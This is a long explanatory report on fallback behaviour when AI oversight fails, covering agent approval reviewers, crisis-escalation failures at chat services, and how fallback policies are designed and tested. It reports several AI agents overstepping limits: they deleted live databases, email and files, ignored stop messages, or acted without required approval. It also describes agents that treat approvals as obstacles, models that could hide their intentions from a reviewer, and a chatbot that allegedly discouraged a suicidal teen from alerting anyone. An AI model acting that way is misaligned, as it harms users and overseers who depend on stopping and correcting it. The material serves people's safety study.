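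OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and a separate reviewer agent decides whether Codex may take actions that reach outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that after a denial, Codex must find a materially safer way to continue or ask the user. The turn ends after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

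Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action is unsafe. OpenAI does not specify whether the action then runs. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex passes the request to the user, which helps only if the user is there. The message to the agent is accurate and may stop it from abandoning a harmless step. The message should also say that the agent still has no permission, because an agent trying to finish a task could read it as encouragement to proceed.

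### When no person answers

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes guidance for customers who build their own agents. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* treats an approval process without a timeout as a mistake, because the agent stalls indefinitely when no reviewer is available. A request that times out should go to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system should use a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation".

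Step Functions, Amazon's service for running a sequence of tasks, has timeout settings. For agents made with Bedrock Agents, the customer's own application has to handle the timeout, so a customer who assumes that Amazon does this may not have one.

An agent that is waiting can also look like one that has crashed. AgentCore, which runs agents on Amazon's computers, regularly checks that an agent still responds and ends the session after 15 minutes without a reply. If waiting for approval stops the agent from answering these checks, a reviewer who takes 20 minutes will find the session gone. Amazon tells programmers to run the wait separately so that the agent can keep answering.

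Requiring approval only for risky actions reduces the number of requests that reach people. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends letting agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifying an operator about medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. It also advises customers to monitor the length of the approval queue, which would give the kind of warning that Waymo lacked when its cars all requested help at once.

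The table gives the documented behaviour in each case. The dates are those of the documentation, because the companies change these products often.

| Product | Failure | Default | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Server gives no verdict | Denies the action | November 2026 |
| Claude Code auto mode | Repeated blocks with no user to ask | Action does not run, but the agent keeps working | November 2026 |
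| Claude Code auto mode | Classifier cannot review a subagent's report | Delivers the report with a note to verify it | November 2026 |
| Claude Code auto mode | Conversation too long for the classifier | Asks the user, or ends the run if there is none | May 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | Reviewer times out | Reports a timeout to the agent and, according to Vaughan, asks the user | April–May 2026 |
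| Azure content filter | Filter returns an error | Probably returns the answer unfiltered, with an error object | Undated |
| AWS guidance | Nobody answers in time | Asks someone else or, typically, blocks the action | June 2026 |

Failing closed can leave most of an agent's actions unblocked. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's own agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. If the reviewer had been down and Codex had refused all 720, about 93% of the actions would still have been allowed, though some of them would have depended on a refused one.

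Refusing all 720 would have blocked 713 approved actions to stop seven. Under the rule that compares the two losses, this is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than 713/7, or about 102, times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. Deleting a database would easily pass that test, but downloading a public file might not, so a developer could let the agent continue with public downloads during an outage. There were probably more than seven harmful requests, because in OpenAI's tests with invented cases, the reviewer caught only 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went too far.

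### A migration stopped halfway

Refusing the next action is not enough if the agent is already partway through a task. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 100,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one overnight, in batches of 1,000. For each batch, it locks the accounts so nobody can change them, copies them, checks the copies, switches the website to the new copies and unlocks the accounts. It has also paused the nightly backup because the backup would slow the copying.

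At 2:10 a.m., after copying batch 61 but before switching the website to it, the agent finds 40 pairs of accounts that share an email address. It would merge each pair, but merges are irreversible, so it needs approval from the administrator, who is asleep.

If the agent simply halts, the check prevents 40 bad merges, but 1,000 customers cannot use their accounts until someone arrives at nine. The backup stays off, and the agent's password for both databases still works for anyone who steals it. Restarting the job from the beginning could make things worse, because customers in the first 60 batches may have placed orders or changed their addresses in the new database, and a fresh copy from the old one would overwrite those changes.

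The agent should therefore start by saving its progress somewhere that survives a crash. It should record that the website is using the new copies of batches 1 to 60, that batch 61 exists only as a copy, and that the backup is paused.

The agent then has to undo or finish the unfinished change. Undoing it is easy here because the old database still holds the valid accounts. The agent deletes its 1,000 copies, unlocks the accounts and restarts the backup before waiting for an answer. If it had already switched 990 of the 1,000 accounts, customers might be using the new copies, and undoing the migration could lose their changes. Finishing the last ten would be safer if none of them is a duplicate. The administrator should decide how to handle each case when she approves the migration, since nobody will be there to ask at 2:10.

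The clean-up may also need a check. In auto mode, Claude Code sends most commands that affect a production database to the classifier, which blocks production migrations by default. If the classifier has failed, failing closed also blocks the repair. Anthropic lets users write allow rules, most of which apply before the classifier runs. The administrator could write one for a single script that deletes the agent's copies, unlocks the batch and restarts the backup. The agent would then have standing authority for one action with a known result.

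A database can do some of the repair without the agent. In a transaction, the database treats several changes as one. If the program making them disconnects before the transaction finishes, the database discards them all and releases the locks, even if the agent has crashed. But a transaction in one database usually does not cover changes in another, and it cannot take back an email the agent has sent.

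The agent should give up the credentials that let it change data only after cleaning up, because it needs them for the clean-up. Credentials that expire after, say, 30 minutes also protect the shop if the agent crashes, but they must last longer than the slowest repair takes. Credentials should also permit only what the task requires. The agent that deleted a database in nine seconds used a token that someone had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed it to destroy live data.

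With read-only access, the agent can use the wait to work out which of the 40 pairs of accounts probably belong to the same customer. It should also tell someone what has happened, with a message such as "Batches 1 to 60 are live. I have undone batch 61. Forty pairs of accounts need your decision, and I will change nothing until you answer." The shop's data is stable, so the agent can send this to a second approver and does not need to wake anyone.

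The request for approval should also expire. Suppose the administrator sees the 2:10 a.m. request at nine and taps "approve". By then, a customer may have closed one account in a pair or changed its email address, but the agent would merge accounts using a list that is nearly seven hours old. If the request expires at 4 a.m., her tap does nothing, and the agent makes a new list and asks again.

Running the shop on two databases is safe enough for a few days. After a few months, staff may have forgotten which accounts are where, and a sales report drawn from only one database will be wrong. The message should therefore include a deadline for finishing or reversing the migration.

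### What the model should do when nobody is there

Software around a model can block an action or cut off the model's access, but programmers cannot write a rule for every situation, so AI companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes between an absent overseer and a compromised one. When waiting for a person would cause a long delay, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while it continues or making its choices easy to reverse. It should be especially careful just before a destructive action, because that is when waiting is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has taken over its chain of command, for example by stealing the model, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should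 not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relied mainly on limits agreed in advance for when checks or approvals were unavailable. Under it, an assistant working on its own needs an agreed scope that includes a time or condition at which it must stop unless someone renews the approval.

The argument for passivity is that developers cannot yet verify that a model's judgement is sound, so they want people to be able to correct it. If the model acts on its own judgement whenever those people are missing, it relies on that judgement exactly when nobody can correct a mistake. Letting it do so would also reward anyone who cut off contact, as the clerk's payment rule did.

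An agent can also be wrong about whether it still has legitimate overseers. Suppose someone takes over its chain of command in one run out of 100,000 and the agent always notices, but in one run out of 1,000 it reaches the same conclusion by mistake. In a million runs, it would be right ten times and wrong about 1,000 times, so about 99% of the times it believed its overseers were compromised, they would not be. If it responded by locking out the administrator or sending the company's data to the police, it would nearly always be doing so to innocent people, while stopping work by mistake would do much less harm.

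One objection is that the same numbers also imply about 1,000 abandoned tasks. An attacker could cause many more by planting a sentence in a document saying that someone has stolen the account of the agent's administrator. An agent should therefore give little weight to such claims in the material it works on, and look for evidence where outsiders cannot write. If it is suspicious, it could also ask a second person to confirm, as an employee would after a strange email from the boss.

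The more serious objection is that an abandoned task can hurt people. The shop's customers would lose access to their accounts, and an agent that manages a hospital's medicine orders could leave a ward without insulin. As with the robot and its heavy box, a passive agent should start nothing new, but it should still bring unfinished work to a safe state by steps that someone approved in advance. Some tasks may have no safe state. The hospital would need a second overseer, or staff who can take over the orders, before letting an agent manage them.

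A capable model will sometimes see a better way out than anyone planned, and following the approved steps will then do avoidable harm. This case for giving models more initiative will arise more often as they improve. But until developers can tell good improvisation from bad, they cannot allow one without the other. A model that has thought of a better way out can still describe it in its message and leave the decision to whoever answers.

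Agents given written guidance also face pressure to finish the job. Anthropic notes that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training a coding agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. They also warn that Auto-review would not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. A model's passivity is therefore a useful addition to expiring credentials and fixed rules, but it cannot replace them.

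### What users could see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues studied what people could do when an AI system went wrong. They started with 3,754 records from two public AI incident databases, as of June 2026, and kept 695 in which a deployed system had failed someone who used or encountered it. In 242 of these, the system had high autonomy, meaning it led the work while a person only delegated, approved or watched. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 types, six of which concern seeing, stopping or undoing what the system did.

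| Type of failure | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| User could not see what the system was doing | 38 | 19 |
| User could not easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| Problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
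| Harm could not be undone or put right | 42 | 20 |

One incident can appear in several rows. The counts also depend on what journalists and others chose to report, so they don't show how common each failure is, and the researchers draw no conclusions from the differences. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed roughly 230 in all. Still, autonomous systems make up a high share of the cases with no time to act, which one would expect because an agent can finish its task before anyone has read its first message.

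One user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a computer desktop but could not see which files it was removing. A folder holding about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. If the agent had listed the files first, the user could have spotted the folder.

A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source tool, begin deleting her email. She repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she got to her computer and shut the program down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. A stop button has to act on the program that runs the agent, or on the account the agent uses, rather than send the agent a message, so that it takes effect whatever the model does.

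Some people harmed by an AI agent have no way to intervene. An agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list, though nobody had asked it to, and could not put the person back when its user asked it to undo the change. The stranger had never dealt with the agent.

A company may also discover a missing check only after an outage. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was using an engineer's access rights to fix a fault when it deleted and rebuilt part of a live system. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but Kiro made them without it. One AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards, although this was at least the second such disruption in a few months. In a similar case in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to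 change nothing. The customer learned of the deletion only once it was complete.

Wang and colleagues conclude that users can hand over authority to an agent or shut it off, but have few controls in between. They also observe that an instruction typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against others. The read-only state in the migration example could be one of the missing controls. If the Meta director had been able to use her phone to revoke the agent's permission to delete email, she would have kept most of her email, and the agent could still have listed what it had already deleted.

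## AI chat services that detect danger but do not reach anyone who can help

A chat service's filter can flag a user who may be about to hurt himself or someone else without anyone who could help hearing about it. When an AI agent's filter breaks down, by contrast, nobody learns whether a message was dangerous.

### Detecting, deciding and reaching

Helping a user in danger takes three steps. The service has to detect the danger, usually with a classifier that scores messages for signs of it. A reviewer or a rule then has to determine whether the danger is serious enough to contact anyone. Finally, the warning has to reach someone who can act, such as a parent or a local police officer.

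Suppose a classifier detects 95% of users in serious danger, the company decides to contact someone in 40% of those cases, and half of its attempts reach a person who can help. Help then reaches 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 19% of the users in danger. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 20%, while reaching someone in 90% of attempts would raise it to 34%.

A chat service usually fails closed by refusing to answer. If the chatbot cannot confirm that a question about suicide is harmless, it declines to answer, which keeps dangerous information from someone who might use it. Ortutay (2025) reported on a study in which three popular chatbots generally avoided the riskiest questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still hurt people.

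A suicidal user who gets a refusal is still suicidal and alone, and he may decide there is no point in telling anyone else. Adding a crisis line number helps if he is willing to call, but it leaves escalation to the person in danger. The exchange can look like a success in the company's records, as can a prisoner's call that staff answer but never act on.

Closing the user's account is a stronger form of refusal and has the same weakness. It also stops the company from seeing what he writes next, unless he comes back and the company recognises him.

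### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The details below about his conversations with ChatGPT are allegations from their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), not court findings.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and picture and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16.

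In March, Adam told the chatbot about several suicide attempts. The chatbot sometimes suggested that he seek help, but it did not end the session or start any emergency procedure after he wrote that he would do it "one of these days". When he said he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would stop him, the chatbot allegedly urged him not to, discouraging the one way he had found to alert someone.

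According to the alleged record, detection also failed when Adam's last photograph scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages made its meaning plain. But the system had detected enough to act on well before then. If OpenAI had sent only the messages that scored above 90% to a trained reviewer, it would have had 23 chances to notice him.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI said in a blog post that its new GPT-5 model had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and emotional reliance, Fortune (2025) reported. Those improvements concern how the chatbot answers, not whom the company contacts. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that ChatGPT directed suicidal users to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK, but that OpenAI did not automatically refer them to the police,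 out of respect for their privacy. If the same policy applied while Adam was writing, even a high-confidence flag would not automatically have led to a call to the police.

A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI describes ChatGPT in these cases as a "software based service", which could put it outside the law on defective products. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that families are still in court to find out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

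### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that she killed her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an educator at the secondary school. Police found her dead at the school from an apparently self-inflicted gunshot wound. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

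OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it, partly to decide whether to tell the police. They decided not to because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning". 1News (2026) reported that OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

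Accounts of that decision differ. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm that represents the Raines, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police. OpenAI has confirmed only that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). British Columbia's government alleges in a lawsuit that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leaders declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

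The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so the threshold would have failed even if reviewers were right in June that no attack was imminent. A rule that covers only imminent danger needs to be paired with some response to serious danger that is further off, such as a second review a month later. The ban made a second review harder, because Van Rootselaar used another account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

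OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria some months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February. A case can now qualify for referral even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the scores at which software flags possible violence.

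The admission suggests that the obstacle was OpenAI's decision rather than its detection of the danger, although OpenAI made the admission knowing how the case had ended. A fairer test is how many other old cases the new criteria would catch. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

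British Columbia sued OpenAI in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the province's claim that one telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police "could have prevented the tragedy". A call might have done so, but only if the police had grounds to act in June and their action still had an effect the following February. OpenAI gave the conversations to the police after the shooting but has refused to show them to the province, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

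On 18 November, OpenAI told the court that it should not share psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The argument has some merit, since a therapist knows her patients and sees far fewer of them. But the difference matters less once trained staff have read a particular user's messages and discussed calling the police.

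### When the parent does not answer

OpenAI has a different plan for minors. The company said in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, it will try to contact the parents, and will contact the authorities if it cannot reach them and harm is imminent. OpenAI explained elsewhere that a small trained team first reviews what the software has flagged. The company then alerts parents by email, text message and phone notification unless they have opted out.

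OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT includes a real fallback, which is to contact emergency services if a parent does not respond. When OpenAI announced the plan, it was still working out when and how to reach those services, and Altman acknowledged open questions about which authorities to call and at what threshold, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes the alerts to parents but not what happens if no parent responds.

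In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old tells the chatbot at 1:10 a.m. that she intends to end her life that night. At 1:20 a reviewer reads the flagged message and sends her father three alerts, but his phone is on silent. Because all three were delivered, the service may record that it contacted a parent. The plan needs to limit how long the reviewer waits for a reply, and to count only a reply as contact.

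Suppose the reviewer waits fifteen minutes and then decides to call the police. The account has no home address, and the girl's internet connection appears to come from a city 200 kilometres away, where her phone company routes its traffic. An emergency call from the reviewer's office would reach the local dispatcher, so the reviewer spends ten minutes finding out how to reach the distant city's police. At 1:45 they ask for an address, which she doesn't have, so nobody is on the way even though the service has contacted two parties.

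The company could prevent most of this by asking the parent for a home address and a second contact when they set up the account. The reviewer could then wait five minutes for a reply, call the girl's aunt at 1:25, and give the local police an address at the same time. Meanwhile, the chatbot should keep talking to the girl, because no one else is in contact with her and only she is certain to know where she is. It could ask for her location and whether an adult is in the house.

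These details help only if a parent has linked an account to the child's. OpenAI also estimates users' ages and treats doubtful cases as under 18, but the reviewer cannot identify the parents from an age estimate. Some children are in danger because of a parent, so the reviewer must be able to skip the first contact. The alert should also reveal as little as possible. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a policy of giving parents and emergency responders only the information they need to protect the teenager.

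### What California requires companies to publish

California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. An analysis for the California Legislature gives Replika and Character.ai as examples of companion chatbots and contrasts them with general-use models such as ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the law covers the service involved in both cases above.

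Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis line or similar service. They must publish the details on their websites, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) explains. They must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI and remind them every three hours to take a break.

California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027. Each report must describe the operator's protocols and give the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous year, without personal information. The office will post data from these reports online. People injured by a violation can sue. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, though Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety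 rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law does not suggest any.

An outsider can check whether a company has published a protocol, and can send test messages to see whether the chatbot follows it. The yearly count of referrals is much harder to interpret. If two services have a million users each, and one reports 50,000 referrals and the other 5,000, the first may be better at noticing people in danger, or it may show a crisis number whenever someone mentions a bad day. The count does not show how many users needed help, how many of them the service missed, or whether anyone called the number.

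A high count of referrals also does not mean that the conversations went well. A report of this kind would have counted a referral each time ChatGPT gave Adam Raine a crisis number, regardless of what the chatbot wrote next. Because the referral goes to the user, an operator can meet this duty without contacting anyone else.

According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required reports on how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether from the user or the chatbot, and regular third-party audits with a published summary. The enacted law requires neither. The reports would at least have let readers compare the number of referrals with the number of times users raised the subject.

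### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Contacting someone earlier would save some lives but also produce many false alarms, because serious danger is rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 is about to commit serious violence, and a classifier flags 99% of such users (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

If one of 100,000 users is dangerous, a classifier that is 99% accurate for both dangerous and harmless users will almost certainly flag that person. It will also flag 1% of the harmless users, or about 1,000 people, so a flagged user has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

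The ratio of false alarms to true ones depends on how common the danger is. If one user in 1,000 is in danger, there are 100 real cases among 100,000 users. The same classifier flags 99 of them, along with 999 users who are not in danger, or about ten false alarms for each true one. Suicidal thoughts are much more common than plans for a mass shooting, so alerts about suicide should be wrong less often.

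Human review raises the chance that a flagged case is real. In a service with 100 million users, the classifier in the first example flags 990 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. Spending five minutes on each case would take about 83,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 50 people. If the reviewers keep 90% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false ones, 891 real cases and about 10,000 false ones remain, so about 8% of the remaining cases are real.

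Contacting someone is worthwhile when the chance of real danger exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the harm that contact prevents when the danger is real and *C* is the harm it causes when it is not. If a police visit has a *B* of 1,000 and a *C* of 50, the threshold is about 5%. Showing the user a crisis number prevents less harm but does almost no harm when it is unnecessary. If its *B* is 100 and its *C* is 0.01, the threshold is about 0.01%.

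Given these figures, the service should show the crisis number to everyone the classifier flags and call the police only after a reviewer has confirmed the danger. A single threshold for all responses would be too high for showing the crisis number or too low for calling the police.

### Whether to lower the threshold for calling the police

Lowering the threshold for police referrals does more harm than one would expect from the 8% figure. If more cautious reviewers keep 97% of the real cases instead of 90%, but dismiss only 95% of the false ones, they refer about 69 more dangerous people and 40,000 more harmless ones. That is about 580 needless police visits for each additional real case. At 50 points of harm each, these visits far outweigh the 1,000 points that one real case is worth. A telephone call from a trained counsellor, at 1 point of harm, could still be worthwhile.

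A needless police visit may do almost no harm if it is only a polite conversation at the door, but officers who arrive at night expecting violence can frighten or injure someone in distress. A person who was writing a crime novel may also end up in a police file. The harm to people who did nothing wrong is hard to estimate.

British Columbia answers the privacy objection by pointing out that OpenAI already had the shooter's name and email address, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. OpenAI could therefore have called the police. Privacy is a weak reason not to report a user whom staff consider dangerous, but a much better reason not to send the police thousands of conversations that a classifier flagged but no person has read.

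People may also stop confiding in the service, and this effect is the hardest to measure. Suppose a service gets help to 10% of the suicidal users who write to it, and a lower threshold would double this to 20%. If more than half of these users stop writing because they fear a visit from the police, the service will help fewer people than before. Nobody outside the companies can easily see how many users would leave, and no count includes people who say nothing.

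This objection is weaker when the user has chosen the contact. Some people who confide in a chatbot want someone to find out, as Adam Raine apparently did. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user may need support. This lets the company set a lower threshold for alerts without surprising anyone, because the user agreed to them while well. It would help less with someone planning an attack, who has no reason to name a contact.

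For minors, OpenAI has accepted more false alarms, arguing that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. That is reasonable because a needless message to a parent usually does less harm than a needless police visit. Neither harm justifies silence in a case like Tumbler Ridge if, as the province alleges, reviewers had already read the conversations and recommended a referral, because their review would have ruled out most false alarms.

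## Written policies that can be checked, and whether they reduce harm

OpenAI plans to contact the authorities if a teenager is in imminent danger and no parent answers, but its April 2026 account of the alerts did not say how long it would wait for a parent to answer. Without a stated time limit, people outside the company cannot tell whether a reviewer who waited an hour followed the plan.

### What a fallback policy has to settle

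A fallback policy that people can check needs seven entries. The table shows them for the agent that tidies a company's storage and needs an administrator's approval to delete files.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The administrator has not answered a deletion request |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, then another 15 for her deputy |
| Default action | Delete nothing, and continue with work that needs no approval |
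| Who may depart from it | The engineer on call, if the disk will fill before morning |
| Expiry | The request lapses after two hours, and the engineer's permission ends when the disk is less than 80% full |
| Record | A log the agent cannot edit, with the time of each request, reminder and action |
| Test | Once a month, the administrator ignores a request without warning anyone |

The trigger has to be something a person or program can observe. Two managers can disagree about whether supervision was "inadequate", but not about whether a reply came within 15 minutes. Words such as "promptly" and "where appropriate" leave the same room for disagreement in the other entries.

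arc42 also recommends documenting what operators should expect after a system enters its safe state and how they return it to normal.

Some laws require companies to publish a policy, as California's SB 243 does for companion chatbots. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published policy only if the policy specifies what the system does when monitoring or escalation fails.

### Three properties to check on paper

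A policy is complete if it has an instruction for every situation that can arise. It is consistent if no situation has conflicting instructions. It is reviewed if each restriction stays in force only if someone has decided that it should.

To check completeness, a manager lists the facts that affect what staff should do and writes an instruction for every combination of them. To check consistency, she compares the instructions in pairs and looks for a situation that both cover. A prison with 40 directives has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, which are a lot to read, but a program can compare them easily if the conditions are precise. She can also settle many conflicts in advance with a priority rule, such as that saving life overrides every other instruction.

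The requirement to review directives is the easiest to check. If every directive has a review date and an expiry date, as the review of Joshua Kerr's death recommended, the manager only has to look for missing or past dates.

### A decision table for a cell door

Suppose a manager orders staff to open one violent prisoner's door only with an escort of specially trained officers. She adds a written exception that lets staff open it without the escort to save life, if the prisoner does not respond or the escort has not come within three minutes of a medical alarm.

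What staff should do depends on three yes/no facts, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Row | Prisoner responsive? | Escort present? | Medical alarm raised? | Instruction | If the exception is unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Open when there is a reason to | Same |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open now so a nurse can examine him | Same |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Keep the door shut, and call the escort if he needs to come out | Same |
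| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Call the escort, keep talking to him, and open after three minutes if it has not come | No answer if the escort does not come |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Open now and raise the alarm | Same |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Open now | Same |
| 7 | No | No | No | Raise the alarm and open now | No answer |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | Open now | No answer |

Without the written exception, the instructions for rows 4, 7 and 8 depend on how the manager worded the restriction. "Open the door when the escort is present" gives staff no instruction for those rows, while "Never open the door without the escort" requires them to leave an unconscious man locked in. If another policy requires staff to go in to save life, the two instructions conflict.

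The "never" wording passes a completeness check because every row has an instruction. Someone therefore also has to read each row and ask what would happen to the prisoner if staff obeyed it. This takes a few minutes when the manager is writing the directive, and is much harder outside the cell at night.

Rows 5 to 8 reduce to one instruction, so officers don't need to memorise all eight rows. If a prisoner does not respond, the officer should open the door and make sure someone has raised the alarm.

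Row 4 is the hardest to fill in because the prisoner may be seriously ill or may be waiting to attack whoever comes in. The three-minute wait is a compromise between those risks. If he stops responding during the wait, row 8 applies and staff go in at once.

The table also works only if staff know the facts. An officer who thinks a silent prisoner is pretending may count him as responsive, so the policy should define "responsive", for example as answering or moving after staff have knocked and called his name twice. If he has covered the hatch and staff can't tell, they should treat him as unresponsive. Staff will sometimes enter a cell needlessly under this rule, but assuming that he is responsive could leave a dying prisoner without help.

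Each extra yes/no fact doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten facts would give 1,024 rows. The manager should include only facts that change what staff do.

### How to test the policy

A policy can pass every review of its text even if nobody answers the telephone number it lists. Testers find such faults by deliberately causing the failure the policy is meant to handle.

Testers can check a machine or program by cutting the link to its monitor and watching what it does. arc42 recommends triggering every kind of fault the designers have listed, such as a missing setting or a sensor reading outside its normal range. The system should reach its documented safe state within a stated time, for instance half a second for a safety controller. The testers then follow the recovery procedure and check that the system returns to normal on schedule.

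Testing what happens when an approver doesn't respond is different, because the link still works. The tester asks the administrator to ignore one request and tells nobody else. The request arrives, the phone rings, and the software may record a successful delivery. If the deputy has not been alerted after 15 minutes, the program is probably treating delivery as an answer.

Testers should time the response from the start of the emergency until someone takes useful action. They should also report the slowest result, because an average can hide how long some prisoners would wait. If nine drills take one minute each and the tenth takes 11, the average is only two minutes.

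Some drills should take place at night and at shift change, because a drill on a weekday morning, with every manager in the building, doesn't test the difficulties of either. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* explains that a doctor taking over the night shift is responsible for more patients, most of whom she doesn't know, and has less supervision from senior colleagues. At shift change, the people leaving may also assume that their replacements will deal with a problem, while the replacements assume it is already being dealt with.

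Drills carry risks. Officers who run to a pretend emergency are not available for a real one, and an agent that loses its approver on a live system may damage real data. An observer should be able to stop the exercise at once, and a prison should have other staff ready to respond. Software teams can often test on a copy of the system instead.

A run of successful drills can hide a high failure rate. A prison whose staff fail 14% of the time would pass 20 drills in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. To be 95% confident that staff fail less than 1% of the time, it would need about 300 successes in a row. Few prisons could run that many drills, so drills are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out.

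Testers should compare the log with records that the people being tested do not write, such as camera footage, door sensor data or a telephone company's list of calls.

### Why rarely used fallbacks decay

Faults build up unnoticed in a fallback because normal work doesn't depend on it. The battery in an emergency radio runs down, a contractor changes a lock, or the deputy on the call list takes another job.

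Knowledge is also lost when trained staff leave. Suppose a prison trains all its night officers to use a remote release for the cell doors, but trains nobody after that. If a third of the trained officers leave and are replaced each year, 67% of the night staff know how to use the release after one year and 44% after two. If one officer works alone each night, then after two years the officer on duty doesn't know how to use it on more than half of nights.

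Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less its operator practises and the less she knows about what it is doing, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents reduces the overseer's skill and understanding in the same way. For example, people who let an agent write their code can struggle to find even simple faults in it.

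This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from users' own accounts or from older kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how fast reviewers of AI agents lose their skills. But a company could measure this by having its staff do the agent's job by hand every few months and timing them. If a task that took 30 minutes in spring takes 50 in autumn, the fallback is getting worse. New employees should take part too, because they may never have done the task without the agent.

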